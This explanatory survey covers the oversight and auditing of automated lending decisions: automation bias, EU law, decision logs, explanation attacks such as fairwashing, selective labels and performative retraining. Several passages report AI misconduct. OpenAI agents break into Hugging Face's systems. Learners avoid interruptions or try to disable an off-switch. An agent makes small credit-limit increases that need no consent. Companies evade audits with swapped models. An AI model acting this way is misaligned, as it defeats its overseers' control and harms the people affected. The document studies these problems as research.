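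### How people respond to recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it. Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) was an influential early experiment on the problem. Online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or fail to appear in court, and some saw an algorithm's risk estimate. Those who saw the estimate still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate the algorithm was. The estimates also raised their predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

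De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found a more encouraging result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They studied workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the system display some wrong scores. The workers overrode the recommendation more often when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they could use what the caller said and the family's records, whereas Green and Chen's participants had only a short description of each defendant.

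Access to more information does not guarantee good oversight. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, but their own prejudices still influenced them. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the system.

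In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, the participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, they favoured it too, in some conditions up to 90 per cent of the time.

Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed six written cases. Half received correct advice from a language model, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent on average, and the second about 73 per cent. Some of this gap may come from the second group's lack of correct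 advice in those three cases. The trial cannot show how much the errors misled the doctors, because no group worked without AI.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better where people alone outperformed the AI than where the AI outperformed people. This supports referring only the kinds of case that reviewers decide better than the algorithm does.

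The proportion of errors among the cases a person reviews also matters. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. She overrides 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. She corrects 40 errors but introduces about 48 new ones, so the lender would have made fewer errors without her. If a referral rule sends her only 200 cases, 40 of them wrong, then at the same rates she corrects 32 errors and introduces 8.

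### Reviewers with aims of their own

An officer can be skilled and attentive and still work against the organisation's objective. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the strategic decision-maker, who chooses the algorithm and its goals, from the practical decision-maker, who makes the final decision in each case. Its main example is an employment service, where managers want to reduce unemployment and caseworkers decide who gets training. If caseworkers can freely override the algorithm, the managers have no control over which goals the service achieves.

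Limiting the number of overrides may not solve the problem. The lender's board wants to accept first-time borrowers with p up to 0.12. Suppose first-time borrowers with p between 0.10 and 0.12, whom the old rule refused, make up 4 per cent of applicants. An officer whose bonus depends on low defaults refuses all of them, which undoes the board's policy completely even if the lender lets her override only 5 per cent of decisions.

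Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that an organisation can choose the wrong algorithm if it ignores what reviewers will do. For example, a lender might have one rule worth 60,000 euros if officers follow it but only 20,000 after their overrides, and another worth 50,000 if followed and 45,000 after overrides. The lender should choose the second. The researchers suggest choosing the algorithm that gives the best result under reviewers' worst possible overrides. This is safe but may be too pessimistic about reviewers who share the organisation's goals.

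Officers need to know why the board accepts a loss on first-time borrowers, or they will reasonably treat those approvals as errors. The board needs to know why officers override decisions, since an officer who refuses many first-time borrowers may have noticed fraud that the model cannot detect. Where different officers handle different groups, they also need to coordinate, because no single officer sees the overall effect.

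### Does human oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the required oversight. Green argued that the policies can therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security, making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and shifting blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the front-line staff who use it. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its form of oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review that justification before the agency adopts the algorithm.

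The hotline study is one reply, because experienced workers there did catch errors that a fully automatic system would have acted on. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of Green's diagnosis. They warn that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility for harm without the power to prevent it. Their response is to specify what oversight needs. For the lender, their conditions would mean that:

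- The officer has the relevant information, such as the application and the reasons for the referral.
- She can notice it in the time available, without searching several systems.
- She can interpret it, because she has had training and learns how her past decisions turned out.
- She has the authority, skill and willingness to override.
- An override is practical, so that refusing a recommendation does not take an hour when accepting it takes a minute.

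Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single cases from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many decisions, such as too many refusals of northerners. They add that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets reward quick acceptance. If the lender expects an officer to review 60 applications a day, she has eight minutes for each.

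They applied a template based on this framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise documented oversight but did not measure whether it reduced harm, so it does not provide the evidence Green demands. The lender can gather that evidence by running the random comparison described above and by planting known errors, as it can to test its reviewing agents. If the model is acceptable only if officers correct it, and these tests show that they don't, the lender has to repair or replace the model.

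### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of credit can. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have said that a decision with only token human involvement still falls under Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

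The lender's referral rule automatically refuses applicants with p above 0.5, so the lender needs one of these exceptions and a way for refused applicants to reach a person. It would still need both if an officer approved every refusal without reading it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that only supply scores. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to assess customers. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Article 22 may therefore also apply to a vendor that calculates p for each applicant, if the lender's officers almost always follow it.

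Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to review every loan decision or sets a share of errors that overseers must catch.

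These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender's existing algorithm could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to its decisions.

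## What logs, explanations and audits reveal from outside

People who contest an automated decision and the staff who review it need to know how the organisation reached it. An organisation that cannot inspect the inside of its algorithm must rely on the wrapper's records and the algorithm's responses to further cases.

### What a decision record must contain

A record is complete if the lender can run the same data through the same model and rules and get the same decision. For one refused applicant, it might look like this:

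| Item | Example | Why the lender needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Monthly income 1,900 euros, corrected from 19,000 | The application form may show different data |
| Model version | 4.2 | The vendor may have replaced it since |
| Model output | p = 0.104 | The decision alone doesn't show how close the case was |
| Rules and settings | Cut-off 0.10, version 7 of the wrapper's rules | The same score can lead to another decision under other rules |
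| State of the wrapper | 431,000 euros outstanding, no lottery | Caps, fairness shields and lotteries depend on more than the application |
| Person | Officer 17 confirmed the refusal and gave a reason | Somebody has to answer for the decision |

HADA's decision log stores the inputs, version, policy and outcome, but a lender that uses caps, lotteries or human reviewers needs the other items too. A version number is useful only while the lender can run that version, so the lender should keep a copy or get the vendor to promise access. Language-model agents can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the lender has to store what the agent wrote.

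The record proves that the model returned 0.104 and that this output led to a refusal, but it does not show why the model computed 0.104 or what it would have computed for the same applicant in the southern district. Suppose every northerner in the log has a low income and no southerner does. A model that penalises northern postcodes and one that penalises low incomes could then have produced the same log.

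### What a clean test establishes

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of the lender's million past decisions at random, looks for approvals without proof of income, and finds none. The formula used earlier for the uncertainty wrapper gives the upper limit q on the true share of such approvals at 95 per cent confidence. It is the share at which a sample this clean would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

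q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

The million decisions could therefore contain up to about 1,000 violations. The upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of decisions checked without finding a violation, so lowering the bound to 100 violations per million would take about 30,000 clean decisions.

The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. If 30 of the 3,000 applicants were self-employed, the upper bound for that group is 9.5 per cent. The test also covers only the model version that made those decisions.

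Comparing two groups takes more data than many audits have. If the lender approves 70 per cent of southerners and 65 per cent of northerners, the number of people the auditor needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.70 · 0.30 + 0.65 · 0.35] / (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of audits in which the groups have equal rates. The 0.84 gives the audit 80 per cent power, so it detects a real five-point gap four times out of five. Detecting a one-point gap with the same power requires about 33,000 people per group. With only 200 per group, the audit would detect the five-point gap about one time in five, so a lender would learn very little from passing it.

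### Inputs nobody tested

An application form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows 1,048,576 different applications. An auditor who tests 3,000 of them covers less than 0.3 per cent, and two models that give the same answers on those 3,000 could differ on the rest. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

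The bound of 0.1 per cent is consistent with this, because it assumes random sampling and describes a rate among similar cases, so it guarantees nothing about any particular application. If the model wrongly approves everyone with a combination of answers that occurs once in 10,000 applications, about three in four random samples of 3,000 will contain no such application.

An auditor who knows the model's form may need only a small test. Suppose an application has 20 yes-or-no questions and the auditor knows that the model is a scorecard, which adds a fixed number of points for each "yes" and converts the total into the score p. The auditor can then work out the score for all 1,048,576 possible applications by testing the one with every answer "no" and the 20 with a single "yes". But the auditor must learn the model's form from its code or documentation, because queries can only disprove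 the assumption that it is a scorecard.

A dishonest company can exploit the untested cases. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, study a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different model, which agrees with the first on every case the auditor inspected. They prove that the gap between two groups' approval rates can grow by at least

(N − B) / s

B is the number of inspected cases and s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions the company would reverse to widen the gap, namely refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other.

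Suppose there are 1,000 southerners and 1,000 northerners, and the audited model approves 600 of each. To approve every southerner and no northerner, the company would reverse 400 refusals and 600 approvals, so N, the number of reversals, is 1,000. Even if the auditor inspects 200 well-chosen cases, the company can deploy a model whose approval rates for the two groups differ by at least 80 percentage points. In experiments on three datasets, Verma and colleagues found smaller deviations because they limited the company to ordinary model types. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but did not eliminate it.

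The theorem concerns audits that end before deployment. A wrapper that logs every live decision would reveal a gap of 80 points within days if the log is complete. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests auditors' own knowledge as another defence, since a company facing an audit only has to appear fair. Earlier research that Verma and colleagues cite found that such knowledge helps under certain conditions if the auditor keeps it private, but not if the company also has it.

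### Explanations built from inputs and outputs

Even without seeing inside a model, a program can produce explanations by querying it. Some common methods are:

- Counterfactual explanations: the program changes the application until the decision changes, then reports what it changed.
- Surrogate models: the program trains a simple model to imitate the complex one and presents the simple one as the explanation. LIME, a popular tool, does this for a single case. It generates variations of the application, obtains their scores, and fits a linear formula that gives the closest variations the most weight.
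- Shapley values: the program divides the score among the inputs by averaging what each one adds when the program introduces them in every possible order. SHAP is the best-known tool for this.

For example, suppose the model gives a southerner with a high income p = 0.06. A low income alone raises this to 0.08, a northern postcode alone raises it to 0.09, and both together raise it to 0.13. The low income adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.03. The northern postcode adds 0.03 or 0.05, so its Shapley value is 0.04. The two values add up to the full increase of 0.07.

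The calculation needs scores for applications that nobody submitted, and a model's owner can exploit this. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that combines a discriminatory model, a harmless model and a detector for unusual queries. The harmless model answers queries that seem to come from an explanation tool, so LIME and SHAP make the decisions look fair, while the discriminatory model still scores real applicants.

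A surrogate can also match most decisions and still give the wrong reason for them. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the original model refused all 500 northerners, accepted all 500 southerners and ignored income. A surrogate that refuses everyone with a low income agrees with it in 800 cases out of 1,000. It suggests that income decides who gets a loan and that the districts' refusal rates differ by 60 percentage points, when the real difference is 100 points.

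Fairwashing means choosing an explanation that makes a model look fairer than it is. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced a method for generating many simple models that approximate an unfair one but are fairer by some measure, so a dishonest company can pick whichever looks best. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such a surrogate can also rationalise later decisions not used to build it, which makes the fairwashing harder to detect.

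One possible check is to compare how well the surrogate imitates the model in each group. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a large difference can suggest fairwashing, but some difference is inevitable in any imperfect surrogate. In the example above, the check would find no difference, because the surrogate matches the model for 80 per cent of northerners and 80 per cent of southerners.

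Counterfactual explanations can be accurate and still mislead. With a cut-off of 0.10, the low-income northerner with p = 0.13 would get a loan if she earned more (p = 0.09) or lived in the south (p = 0.08). A lender that mentions only her income gives her a true explanation but hides the role of her postcode. The lender could prevent this by committing in advance to a rule for choosing which explanations to give, and by letting an auditor generate the others.

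### Explanations written by language models

HADA's controller explains loan decisions to customers, but its evaluation did not test whether the explanations matched how the decision tree made those decisions. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models' justifications of their own decisions tend not to reflect their actual reasoning. The finding does not cover explanations of another system's decisions, where the problem may be worse because the language model did not make the decision. If it receives only the application and the score, it can give reasons that usually matter in lending, such as high debts, even if the model that produced the score ignores debts.

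The lender can reduce the guesswork by giving the language model the Shapley values and the rule that applied. It can also test specific statements in the draft letter before sending it. To test the statement that the applicant would have got the loan with another 200 euros a month, the wrapper can submit the application with that change to the scoring model. A vague statement such as "your financial profile was too weak" cannot be tested this way, so the lender should not accept it as an explanation.

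### Asking about the point of disagreement

An overseer who can understand only a short description of a model has to choose what that description covers. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this choice as a game between a principal, such as a regulator, and an agent, such as a lender, who builds the model. In their main analysis:

1. The lender wants the most accurate predictions, measured by squared error.
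2. The regulator wants somewhat different predictions, for example ones that differ less between groups.
3. Both know the statistical pattern in the data, but the regulator cannot take in the whole model. She sees only a linear regression of its scores on a few variables.
4. She sets the coefficients that this regression must have, and the lender chooses the most accurate model that complies.

The lender then follows the regulator's instructions for those few variables and does what it likes with the rest. Suppose the two disagree only about how much the postcode should count. If the regulator asks about past defaults because they explain most of the score, the lender can comply fully and go on using the postcode as before. If she asks about the postcode, she removes the disagreement and can leave the other variables to the lender. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best description is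 the one that best captures the difference between the two sides' preferred models. For a regulator who wants smaller gaps between groups, that description consists of the variables that best predict group membership.

The regulator could instead allow only models simple enough for her to understand completely. Write f for the lender's preferred model, g for the regulator's, and x for the few variables she can examine. Allowing a complex model with a constrained description is better for her when

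min E[(f − g − β·x)²] < min E[(g − β·x)²]

where each side takes the coefficients β that make it smallest. The left side is the part of the disagreement that her description misses, and the right side is the accuracy she loses by insisting on a simple model. Restriction is therefore better when the disagreement is large and spread over many variables, or when a simple model would serve her almost as well as a complex one. If the two sides agree about each applicant's risk and merely care about different applicants, a flexible model suits both, and a restriction would create a conflict by forcing it to compromise between them.

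They tested this on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables, using minority status estimated from names and addresses. Each description covered five variables, and applicants with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85 per cent counted as approved.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
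| Simple, five variables | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, description of the score in general | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, description targeted at group differences | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted description almost eliminated the gap in approvals and left the model more accurate than the simple one. But average scores still differed by four points, so a lender using a different cut-off might still find a gap.

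In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. Switching from the lender's simple model to the targeted description reduced the recession error from 0.196 to 0.156 but raised the error in normal times from 0.104 to 0.125. The paper's lender gives normal times a weight of 80 per cent and a recession 20 per cent, so the simple model would have suited it better. Blattner and colleagues report that less strict versions of the constraint can benefit both sides.

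A wrapper can impose such a constraint without retraining the model. The researchers did this in their tests by correcting the scores of finished models. If northerners' scores average 0.06 higher than southerners' and the board will accept a gap of only 0.02, the wrapper can subtract 0.04 from each northerner's score. The scores would then no longer be calibrated, and the lender would lose some profit. The lender must also know where it disagrees with the model, because it can't ask a targeted question about a problem nobody has thought of. It should calculate the description from real decisions rather than rely on the vendor's, because a vendor could choose a flattering one.

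### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues compare black-box access with three other kinds. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers everything inside the system. Outside-the-box access covers its context, including training data, documentation and internal test results.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that black-box queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, and that they offer little help in tracing a failure to its cause. With white-box access, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make a system fail. Outside-the-box access might be even more useful for the lender's model. The vendor's documentation could state in one sentence that the model predicts missed payments in the first six months, whereas an auditor with only the scores would have to work this out by comparing them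 with the outcomes of completed loans.

Companies resist giving such access because it could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, hosting them in secure rooms at the company, and having them sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasises the advantages of black-box access more and calls it the necessary minimum. A black-box test works on any kind of model and provides evidence of how the actual system behaves, which documentation alone cannot provide. The paper does not specify when an auditor needs more access. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough for every audit.

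In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size.

| Task | Systems tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's inner layers, especially the early ones |
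| Detect lies in replies | 4 large language models | Access to the first inner layer, with modest gains from data and computing power |

More access did not always help the auditing network with kinds of lie it had not seen in training. The fairness test used artificial data with only five inputs, and other auditing methods might do better with the same resources, so the results do not establish how much access a real audit needs. They suggest that a lender with a limited budget should spend it on more cases if it wants to measure a gap, and negotiate for access if it suspects the vendor of cheating.

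The terms of an investigation can also limit auditors' access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. An audit report should therefore state what the auditors were not allowed to examine.

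### Duties to log, explain and validate

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, while banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. Like the Act's oversight duties, these rules apply to credit scoring from December 2027. The Act lists specific items to log for certain biometric systems but not for credit scoring, so a lender has to work out what to log in order to reproduce a decision. Six months is too short to check a model against loans that run for years, but data protection law requires a reason for keeping personal data longer.

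Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, where EU law does not already provide one. For automated credit decisions, the GDPR already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in a case about an Austrian woman whose mobile phone operator refused her a contract worth 10 euros a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was in fact good.

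The court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and according to the commentary, neither is a detailed account of every step. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result, could be appropriate. A lender could follow that suggestion but mention only the applicant's income when her postcode also mattered, and so fail to describe what it actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A lender whose vendor keeps the model secret should therefore have a contract that allows this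 disclosure.

US banking regulators put more emphasis on validation. Their April 2026 guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough influence to bring about change. Validation includes examining the model's design and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. If a bank cannot easily examine a model's theory, it can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

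The guidance also recommends that a bank keep a model inventory and documentation that helps it track recommendations, responses and exceptions. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and applies suitable controls, such as limits on use. The guidance is not enforceable, but supervisors can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

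## How the wrapper and the wrapped system change each other

A wrapper that works on past data may stop working once its own decisions shape the data. The lender's approvals affect its later records, the vendor's next model and sometimes the borrowers' risk of default.

### Missing outcomes

The lender has no repayment data on the applicants it refused, which is an example of what *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls the selective labels problem. Employers face it too, since they see the job performance only of the people they hire.

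As a result, the lender can discover that it wrongly accepted an occupation, but not that it wrongly blocked one. Suppose it makes 20 trial loans in each of several occupations, and its wrapper then blocks any occupation where more than 10 per cent of borrowers defaulted. If taxi drivers' true default rate is 5 per cent, three or more of the 20 will still default about 8 per cent of the time. The wrapper then blocks taxi drivers for good, so the lender makes no further loans from which it could learn that this was wrong. With 25 occupations as safe as taxi driving, the wrapper would wrongly exclude about two. By contrast, if an occupation with a true rate of 15 per cent passes the trial by luck, it keeps receiving loans until further defaults reveal the risk.

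The same gap affects fairness measures. The lender cannot fully check equal opportunity, because it does not know which refused applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which simulates a lender, therefore distinguishes the true disparity from the observed one. A model can still score refused applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), for example, uses applications to the Australian bank CommBank and trains a default model on the funded ones. But there are no repayment records to check such scores for refused applicants.

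One remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. Suppose the lender is unsure whether a blocked group defaults at a rate of 5 or 15 per cent. It makes 100 loans to the group as a test and unblocks it if fewer than ten borrowers default. The lender earns 5,000 euros on average from these loans if the true rate is 5 per cent and loses 5,000 if it is 15 per cent. The test leads to the wrong decision about 3 per cent of the time in the first case and 6 per cent in the second. If 500 people from the group apply each year, unblocking a safe group earns the lender 25,000 euros a year. The test is profitable on average if the chance that the block was a mistake is above one in seven, ignoring the test's errors and counting only one year of later lending.

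Borrowers who default also suffer, and a refused applicant may object that someone just like her was accepted by lottery. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies an algorithm that screens job applicants partly in order to learn about them. Ideally, the study would have assigned screening methods at random, but it had to rely on old records, which had no outcomes for candidates the firm never interviewed.

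Another remedy is to calculate bounds from existing decisions. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 100 applicants to each of two loan officers. The stricter officer approves 40, of whom 2 default. The default rate for all 100 would be 2 per cent if the 60 she refused had all repaid, and 62 per cent if they had all defaulted. Her colleague approves 80, of whom 6 default, which gives a range of 6 to 26 per cent. Apart from chance differences, both officers saw the same kind of applicant, so the narrower range applies to all applicants. If the lenient officer would also approve everyone the strict one would, the extra 40 borrowers account for 4 defaults, a rate of 10 per cent, which is the break-even point.

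Bounds require no extra loans, but they can be too wide to settle a decision, and they depend on officers deciding differently and receiving cases at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences in a method for training models. The researchers tested it on 10,459 approved home-loan applications, hiding some of the known outcomes. The version based on bounds tended to be more stable than the one that estimates an exact risk.

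### Retraining on data the wrapper has shaped

When a vendor retrains its model on recent loans, the wrapper's correction may start to cause errors. Suppose the old model scored applicants at 0.10 when their true risk was 0.15, and the wrapper multiplied every score by 1.5 to compensate. The retrained model returns accurate scores. If the wrapper keeps multiplying them by 1.5, an applicant with a true risk of 0.08 gets a score of 0.12, and the lender refuses someone who would have earned it 20 euros on average.

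If the vendor and the wrapper both update frequently, the scores can swing back and forth. Suppose the scores are 0.02 too low, and the vendor and the wrapper each add 0.02. The scores are now 0.02 too high, so both subtract 0.02, which makes the scores 0.02 too low again. The lender can avoid this by letting only one of them correct the scores at a time.

A model trained on past decisions instead of repayments, as HADA's trees may have been, also copies refusals that had nothing to do with the applicant, such as those made in a month when the lender had reached its funding cap. The lender can use its decision records to find these refusals and keep them out of the training data.

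Decisions can also change the outcome that the model predicts. In the simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a borrower's credit score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after default, while a refused applicant's score does not change. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), another lending simulation, a repaid loan also adds to the borrower's wealth. Refusing applicants therefore denies them a chance to become more creditworthy by repaying a loan.

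Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Write θ for a model, D(θ) for the data that arise when an organisation uses it, and ℓ for its prediction error on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

In words, retraining on the data that the model's own use produces gives the same model back.

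For example, suppose the lender gives borrowers with higher risk scores less time to repay, which makes default more likely. In one group, a score of p leads to a default rate of 0.06 + 0.4p. If the model starts at p = 0.08, the group defaults at a rate of 0.092, so retraining raises the score to 0.092. The next two rounds raise it to 0.097 and then 0.099, and it settles at 0.10, where 10 per cent of borrowers default, as predicted.

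*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, states when retraining must converge to a single stable model, namely when

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error function. In the lender's example with squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.4. If each point of score added 1.2 points of default instead, the score would rise with every retraining.

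A stable model can still be a poor one. The group's score of 0.10 is accurate, but the lender's own repayment terms cause 4 percentage points of the 10 per cent default rate. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses the term performative risk for a model's average error on the data that its use produces. With squared error, the performative risk is 0.09 at the stable score. If the lender scored everyone in the group at zero and gave them the longest repayment period, only 6 per cent would default, and it would be 0.06. Repeated retraining would never find this better solution, because each step takes the current default rate as given.

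*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that when the model's influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute, so the paper extends the definition of stability to random mixtures of models. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that suitably regularised retraining can still converge, however strong the model's influence, if part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, such as a borrower's underlying reliability. Retraining then converges to the direction of that part, but the lender would also need scores at the right level, because its cut-off assumes they are calibrated.

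### Learning under intervention

The lender's scoring model changes only when the vendor retrains it, but some systems learn while they work. A reinforcement learner tries actions and gradually takes those that bring higher rewards more often. If a wrapper keeps interrupting it, the learner may adapt to the interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so the average reward for the outdoor job is only 0.5. The robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner considers the outdoor job more important.

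Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the learner's own choice of action, not as something that happens in its surroundings. Whether the learner then ignores interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates. Write R for the reward just received, g for the weight on future rewards, and Q(s, a) for the estimated value of action a in situation s. After reaching a new situation s′, two common algorithms move their estimate for the last action towards these values:

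- Q-learning: R + g · (the highest Q(s′, a) over all actions a)
- Sarsa: R + g · Q(s′, the action actually taken)

Suppose the best action in the next state s′ is worth 1, and the wrapper replaces it half the time with an action worth 0. Q-learning always updates its estimate with 1, while Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, so its estimate includes the effect of the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still learns the best behaviour for a world without interruptions, and that Sarsa may not. A modified version, Safe Sarsa, also learns this behaviour because it updates with the action the learner would have chosen without the interruption.

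The proof assumes a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and a learner that never stops trying every action in every situation. The wrapper therefore cannot interrupt the learner every time from the start, although the probability of interruption may approach 1 over time. The proof also leaves open whether developers can modify policy-search methods in the same way. These methods include common techniques for training language-model agents.

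A learner that takes interruptions into account may avoid the places where they occur. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the best route is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 when they are likely. Another route is never interrupted and is worth 1.8, so the learner takes it when interruptions are likely. At the lender, an agent that raises credit limits could likewise learn to make several small increases that need no consent. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) formally models learners whose actions someone else can change. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that in this work one version of Sarsa tries to disable its off-switch.

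It is useful for a learner to ignore the wrapper's interventions when they are temporary. If an intervention enforces a permanent limit, a learner that ignores it will keep proposing actions that the wrapper has to block.

### Removing or adding a shield

An agent trained with a shield that blocks unsafe actions may never learn to avoid them itself. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this with a two-player version of the game Snake, in which the shield prevented collisions. The researchers trained agents in four ways and had each play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it. The rewards in this test encouraged the agents to take risks.

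| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield on, so a test under normal conditions would not have revealed which ones depended on the shield. Penalties narrowed the gap but did not close it. The results come from one game and apparently from single training runs, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

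Removing the shield gradually may work better. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied agents that see only part of their surroundings. They found that agents could learn to imitate the shield while it was being phased out, and that the agents remained safe afterwards.

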